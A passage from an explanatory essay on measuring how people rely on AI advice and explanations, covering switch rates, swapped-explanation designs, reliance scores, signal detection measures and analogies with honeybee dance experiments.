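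Comparisons within one group are more informative, and they give the explanation mixed support. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were much less likely to adopt a wrong answer after consulting the chatbot. But they might also have been less likely to make the tempting mistake alone, and Shaw and Nave found no link between test scores and following the chatbot in their second experiment. In both experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot.

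Junior doctors do not always defer to AI either. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026), three junior radiologists looked for cleft lips and palates in unborn babies. They followed the AI in only 9.8% of the cases where it was wrong, and with its help they performed about as well as senior radiologists. But the evidence is thin. The individual rates ranged from 5.9% to 11.8%, which would match one or two errors in 17 cases, and the AI's mistakes may have been easy to spot.

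Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of the X-ray experiment, which found that neither the radiologists' experience nor their unaided accuracy reliably predicted who gained from the AI. They also cite evidence that people gain more if they know how often they are right. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a similar result from other researchers. AI advice helped people of low ability most, but among people of equal ability, its value depended on how well they judged their own ability.

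This would explain why expertise alone offers little protection. Suppose a radiologist is right in 90% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and an AI is right in 80% of both. She would do best to keep her own answer in the easy cases and take the AI's in the hard ones, but she can do this only if she can tell which cases she finds hard. If she is equally sure of herself in both, she will either reject advice she needs or accept advice that is worse than her own judgement.

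## How to measure whether people used what the AI said

Studies of judges, radiologists and chatbot users report whether people agreed with the AI, changed their minds and were accurate, but none of these measures directly shows whether people used what the AI said. People may agree with an AI because they had already reached the same answer. They may become more accurate because they follow a good AI more often, whether or not they attend to its reasons. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter has to change one part of the AI's output at a time and compare what people do.

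### Pull, content and discrimination

The pull effect is the change in an action when a message is present, averaged over messages that say different things:

pull effect = share who act with a message − share who act without one

For a dance, the action could be leaving the hive. For an AI's explanation, it could be accepting the AI's answer.

The content effect is the change when the message says one thing rather than another and the delivery stays the same:

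content effect = share who choose A when the message says A − share who choose A when it says B

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people answered correctly 71.0% of the time when the chatbot gave right answers and 31.5% when it gave wrong ones. The content effect is the difference between the two, 39.5 percentage points.

Discrimination is how much more readily people switch to the AI's answer when they should:

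discrimination = switch rate when the AI is right − switch rate when it is wrong

Someone who copies every recommendation has a content effect of 100 points but no discrimination, because she switches to wrong answers as readily as to right ones. Discrimination can also occur without a content effect, because people may doubt their own wrong answers even if they never read the AI's output.

Estimates of pull and content are only reliable if researchers randomly assign who sees which message, as in Wisconsin, where the judge saw the risk score in randomly chosen cases. If people choose for themselves, those who open an explanation may already be less sure of their answer than those who don't.

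### From 83% agreement to 13 points of influence

Suppose that people make 1,000 decisions between two options in a two-step design. Their first choice matches the AI's answer in 700 cases. In the other 300 they switch 42.9% of the time, the rate that Spillner and colleagues found, which comes to 129 switches. If nobody who already agreed with the AI changes her mind, then:

final agreement = (700 + 129) / 1,000 = 82.9%

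People agreed with the AI 83% of the time, but in 70% of cases they had already chosen the same answer before seeing the AI's. They switched to the AI's answer in only 12.9% of cases.

Even 12.9 points may be too high, because people sometimes change their minds when they look at a case again. A control group could look again without seeing the AI's output. If its members changed 5% of the first choices that differed from the AI's hidden answer, about 15 of the 129 switches would probably have happened anyway.

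Spillner and colleagues found a switch rate of 48% when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. For the two rates to average 42.9%, the AI must be right in about 191 of the 300 disagreements:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Switched to the AI's answer** | 92 | 37 | 129 |
| **Kept the first choice** | 99 | 72 | 171 |
| **All disagreements** | 191 | 109 | 300 |

Discrimination is 14 points. The switches corrected 92 mistakes and introduced 37, a net gain of 55 correct decisions. These figures measure how people responded to the AI's answer and whatever came with it, so they cannot show whether anyone used the AI's reasons.

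### Explanations taken from another case

To test the reasons, an experimenter can divide the disagreements at random among three groups. One group sees only the AI's answer. Another also sees an explanation that the AI gave for a different case, and the last sees the true explanation. The switch rates below are invented, and they assume that the AI is right in half of the disagreements:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Average | Discrimination |
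|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 40% | 30% | 35% | 10 points |
| **Explanation from another case** | 50% | 40% | 45% | 10 points |
| **True explanation** | 65% | 35% | 50% | 30 points |

effect of having an explanation = 45% − 35% = 10 points

effect of what it says = 50% − 45% = 5 points

Without the middle group, a researcher would see a rise of 15 points and might credit all of it to the AI's reasons. The average difference of 5 points between true and swapped explanations also understates how much people used those reasons. The true explanation raised switching by 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 5 when the AI was wrong. If the two rates in the last row had been 60% and 30%, the average would have been 45%, the same as with swapped explanations. A researcher who looked only at averages would have concluded that the content made no difference.

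A swapped explanation has to be believable. If it mentions the tuition debts of a student who has none, readers may notice the mismatch and trust the AI less. Those readers are using the content, but their distrust lowers the result in the middle row, which makes the effect of having an explanation look weaker than it is. The experimenter can reduce this problem by choosing an explanation of similar length from a similar case with the same recommended answer. Another group, given placebic explanations, would provide a check because these contain nothing that could contradict the case.

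Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan. People saw an AI's prediction and judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Colouring the words that had influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and colouring random words raised it by 7, so showing which words had influenced the AI added only 3 points. Those 3 points could be due to chance, because the 95% intervals (7 to 13 points and 3 to 10 points) overlap so much.

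Random colouring carries no information about a review, so it probably improved accuracy by making people follow the AI more. Lai and Tan found that people accepted the AI's prediction more often with random colouring than with none. According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the AI consistently outperformed people in this experiment, so following it more would have raised their scores.

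Instead of swapping an explanation, an experimenter can damage it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one AI verdict each on whether the behavior in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or had one kind of flaw:

| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
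| **Sound** | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| **Missing a step** | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| **Contradicting itself** | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| **Inventing details** | 66.3% | 3.38 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that people often trust a verdict they agree with despite flaws in the reasoning. But the last column shows that the content of the reasoning also mattered, since invented details lowered agreement by 0.83 points. Differences between scenarios may have contributed to this drop, because each scenario had only one kind of reasoning. The task may also have contributed, because everyone had to say whether the reasoning contained an error before rating the verdict, which probably made them read more critically than usual.

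The experiment varied tone separately by adding words such as "definitely" or "perhaps". A confident tone made people less likely to report an error but hardly changed their agreement. An experimenter who swaps explanations should therefore match them for tone as well as length.

### What the usual measures leave out

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight reported the agreement rate and eight reported the switch rate. The agreement rate counts cases where the AI influenced people together with cases where they already agreed with it, as in the 83% example. The switch rate excludes prior agreement, but does not by itself show whether people were right to switch.

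Accuracy can rise without people getting better at telling right advice from wrong. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues measured "appropriate reliance" by the share of final decisions that were correct. That share rose from 61.8% when people saw only the AI's overall verdict to 66.9% when they saw the separate verdicts and all the reasons. But the gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice hardly changed, from 11.6 to 12.8 points.

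For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose someone values a house at $160,000, sees an AI's estimate of $135,000 and revises her own to $150,000. The weight is 10/25, or 0.4, so she moved 40% of the way to the AI's figure. The weight is undefined if her first estimate equals the AI's, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. It also doesn't measure whether she should have moved, or whether the AI's reasons influenced her.

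Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two scores in 2023 that cover only disagreements. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches when she was wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she keeps her answer when she was right and the AI is wrong. About half of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used them. In the example of 300 disagreements, relative AI reliance is 48% and relative self-reliance is 66%. For a choice between two options, the scores are related to discrimination by:

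discrimination = relative AI reliance + relative self-reliance − 100%

This gives 48% + 66% − 100% = 14 points, as before. Someone who switches at random half the time scores 50% on both, so their discrimination is zero.

Reporting both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can show whether an explanation makes people more likely to follow the AI in general. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that showed similar examples with explanations that listed important features. Relative AI reliance was higher with examples than with features alone, and relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more likely to follow the AI in general, although the two findings use different comparison groups. The scores can't show whether people responded to the content of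 the examples or just to their presence.

All these measures also treat the AI's output as one thing. Sun counted following the advice, using the explanation and using the evidence separately. People who trusted the AI more reported using its explanations more often (r = 0.26) but the underlying evidence less often, a difference that a single reliance score would have hidden.

### Telling good answers from bad, or just agreeing more

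Some recent work borrows from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats following right advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate, the two standard quantities are:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

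Here *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity measures how well people tell right advice from wrong. A negative criterion means they tend to accept advice whatever its quality.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, published figures that show why both quantities matter. They gave school-leavers difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong, and asked whether each answer was correct. Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw an argument for it, arguments for and against it, or the model's reasoning trace, the text it had generated on the way to the answer. The last two columns follow from the first two:

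| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| **Argument for** | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| **Arguments for and against** | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| **Reasoning trace** | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the reasoning trace told right answers from wrong ones just as well as people who saw the two-sided arguments. The figures therefore do not support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments genuinely improved this ability. The groups differed in their criterion, meaning how readily they accepted answers. People who saw the trace accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones, so they accepted more answers overall. Those who saw the two-sided arguments accepted more right answers but fewer wrong ones, so their overall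 tendency to accept hardly changed. Which format is better depends on whether accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. The evidence for any improvement is also weak, because each group had only 25 people judging eight answers, and the gain in discrimination from the trace, about 15 points, has a standard error of roughly 10.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that evaluations based on accuracy and agreement miss shifts in people's criterion. Signal detection reveals these shifts, but it needs enough cases per person. For example, someone who catches all five errors in a test has a hit rate of 100%, for which *z* is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends a standard correction that adds half a hit and one case, which gives 5.5/6, or 92%.

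### How much the AI's information was worth

People can lose accuracy by following an AI too often, too rarely, or in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues' 2024 framework separates these losses by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the AI and the person are to be right in each case.

In the example of 300 disagreements, suppose for simplicity that the ideal decision-maker can always tell who is right. The numbers below are net gains in correct decisions over keeping every first choice:

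| Strategy | Net gain |
|---|---|
| **Switch in exactly the 191 cases where the AI is right** | 191 |
| **Switch 129 times, always correctly** | 129 |
| **Always follow the AI** | 191 − 109 = 82 |
| **What people did** | 92 − 37 = 55 |

People lost 62 correct decisions (191 − 129) by switching too rarely, which the framework calls reliance loss. They lost another 74 (129 − 55) by switching in the wrong cases, which it calls discrimination loss. They would have done better by following the AI every time. In real data, it is rarely possible to tell from the case whether the person or the AI is right, so the ideal decision-maker would also make mistakes and both losses would be smaller.

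Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment with law-school admission questions and reached a different conclusion from the original researchers, who had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it too much, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept, so persuading people to trust the AI less would not have helped much.

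The researchers' later work asks how much useful information people's decisions leave unused. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the value that a signal adds to a person's decisions is:

added value = best score from the decisions and the signal together − best score from the decisions alone

The "best score" is what an ideal decision-maker could achieve with that information. Any information people use should show up in their decisions. In a study of faked videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's own decisions contained about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their decisions contained about 30%, so they left out more than half of what the predictions offered.

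An experiment with 421 people tested whether this measure predicts which AI helps more. People estimated house prices alone, then again with one of two equally accurate AIs. One AI used two facts that the researchers had disguised so people could not interpret them, and the other used only facts people could understand. The first should have had more to add, and it reduced people's errors slightly more (by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96). Its advantage was larger when the display highlighted where the AI had something to add (6.94 and 5.31 points). *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same point in theory, showing that the value of the AI's output combined with what the person knows usually matters more than the output's value alone.

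This work also helps interpret experiments in which explanations have no effect. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that an explanation calculated from a case and the AI's prediction cannot help an ideal reasoner who already has both. It can help real people only by highlighting information they would otherwise miss. When they reanalysed an experiment on whether product reviews were positive, they found that people's own decisions already captured almost all the information in the explanations. Accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. People may have read the explanations carefully and found nothing they needed.

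The information measures show that a decision reflects certain information, but not where the person got it. A viewer who notices a flickering face would make the same decision whether the AI pointed it out or she spotted it herself.

### Bee experiments as models for AI experiments

The main bee methods each have a rough counterpart for people using AI:

| Bee experiment | AI experiment |
|---|---|
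| A dance conflicts with the follower's memory of a food site | The AI disagrees with the person's first choice |
| A recruit starts her flight from a different place | The circumstances change after the AI gives its advice |
| Dances continue with their directions scrambled | People see explanations from other cases |
| The order of arrival shows which contacts spread the news | Groups get the AI's explanations at different times |

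A disagreement trial is the closest match to the bee experiment, since in both only a receiver who uses the signal changes its choice. But an experienced forager has visited her site many times and knows it has food, whereas a participant may have made their first choice seconds earlier. A bee can also visit both places, as some of Menzel's did, while most experiments with people accept only one final answer. Disagreements are also not a random sample of cases, because they tend to occur when either the person or the AI has made a mistake. Shaw and Nave reduced this problem by deciding at random whether their chatbot would be right.

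Riley's team moved recruits so that the dance's directions no longer led to the food. A comparable test for AI would change the situation so that the reason no longer supports the recommendation. Suppose an AI advises a commuter to take the train because roadworks have closed the main road, and she then hears that the road has reopened. If she used the reason, she may drive, but if she used only the recommendation, she takes the train. Taking the train would therefore show that she had neglected part of what the AI said, whereas a displaced bee that flew to an empty field had used all the dance offered, a direction and a distance. The news might also prompt the commuter to think about the reason for the first time. The pension experiment avoided this problem by testing whether people could apply what they had read to new cases with no AI present.

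Swapped explanations resemble scrambled dances because both keep the form of the signal but break its link to the facts. But a swapped explanation makes a definite claim that readers can compare with the case in front of them. A scrambled dance points in random directions, and bees can discover the problem only by flying out and finding nothing. I'Anson Price's bees followed scrambled dances less over many days. A half-hour online session is too short to show a similar decline, so it could overstate how much poor explanations influence people in the long run.

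Hasenjager's team used the order in which bees reached a feeder to infer which kind of contact had led them there. An organisation could learn something similar by introducing AI explanations in stages, for example to one hospital ward each month in random order. If doctors on each ward start to order a certain test soon after the explanations arrive, the explanations probably caused the change. The random order makes this stronger evidence than the bee data, because bees chose which dancers to follow. But a rollout that varies only the timing measures the effect of having explanations, not the effect of what they say. To measure whether doctors use the content, the hospital would need to give half of the wards explanations that point to one test and the other half explanations that point to another, where both tests are acceptable. Doctors also move between wards and talk to colleagues,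 so some would learn what the explanations say before their own ward receives them. The hospital could not fully track this, because it cannot record every conversation the way Hasenjager's team could film the contacts inside a hive.

### Asking for a first choice

Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a design with two or more steps. Switch rates, the weight of advice and Schemmer's scores all need a first choice, but asking for one may change what people do next. People who have committed to an answer may defend it, or they may examine the case more carefully than usual.

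The evidence on the size of this effect is mixed. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues in which people agreed with the AI less often if they had recorded their own answer first. They also cite work by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, who had people answer first as one of several ways to reduce overreliance. If answering first makes people more careful, two-step experiments will underestimate how readily people follow AI in everyday life. But in another experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, answering first made no clear difference to accuracy.

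*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes a compromise in which people first completed all the cases alone, then saw them again in random order with the AI's help. The delay may weaken their attachment to their first answers, but they might also improve with practice or forget what they chose.

Some studies do not require people to answer on their own first. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), participants could reveal the AI's prediction before making their first guess, so any later change was more likely to come from the explanation than from the prediction. Palod and colleagues asked most people only how familiar a problem was, which avoids committing them to an answer but does not show what they would have chosen on their own.

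An experimenter can measure the content effect without recording a first choice, by randomizing whether the AI recommends A or B, or which explanation people see, and comparing the groups' final decisions. This requires more participants, because people differ in what they would have chosen alone. An experimenter can also assign some people to record a first choice and others not to, which measures the effect of asking for one.

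### A few careful readers

An average content effect can be small because everyone uses the content a little or because a few people use it a lot. Suppose that 10 people in every 100 read explanations closely. They switch in 90% of disagreements when the explanation is true and in 20% when it comes from another case. The other 90 people never read explanations and switch 40% of the time with either. These invented rates give:

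average with true explanations = 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40% = 45%

average with swapped explanations = 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 40% = 38%

The 7-point difference would look the same if all 100 people had been slightly influenced. The distinction matters because better reasons would help the ten readers immediately but wouldn't help the others until they started reading.

To find the readers, an experimenter has to test each person many times with both kinds of explanation. With ten disagreements of each kind, a single person's difference has a standard error of about 22 points, so the experimenter can pick out someone with a 70-point effect but not someone with a 7-point effect. Most experiments on AI explanations gave each person too few disagreements for this. The hidden instruction in Spillner's experiment identified some readers in a single case, but only those willing to obey it.

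### When the reasons confirm what people think

Switch rates leave out the 700 cases in which people already agreed with the AI. In one of these cases, someone may read a sound explanation, check it against the facts and keep the answer she would have given without it. An experiment that compares a true explanation with none will then find no effect.

Whether someone used an AI's explanation depends on what she would have done if the explanation had been bad. An experimenter can test this by giving some people who agree with the AI a flawed explanation for the same answer. If they abandon the answer or ask for a second opinion more often than people who see a sound explanation, the content mattered. Confidence ratings would help too, because a flawed explanation may leave someone less sure without changing her choice.

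People may also scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, according to evidence cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). In the experiment by Park and colleagues, people who agreed more with a verdict were less likely to report an error in the reasoning (r = −0.29), but noticing an error could equally have made them agree less. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter could record people's opinions before they see any reasoning, then give the same flawed explanation to those who share the AI's view and those who do not.
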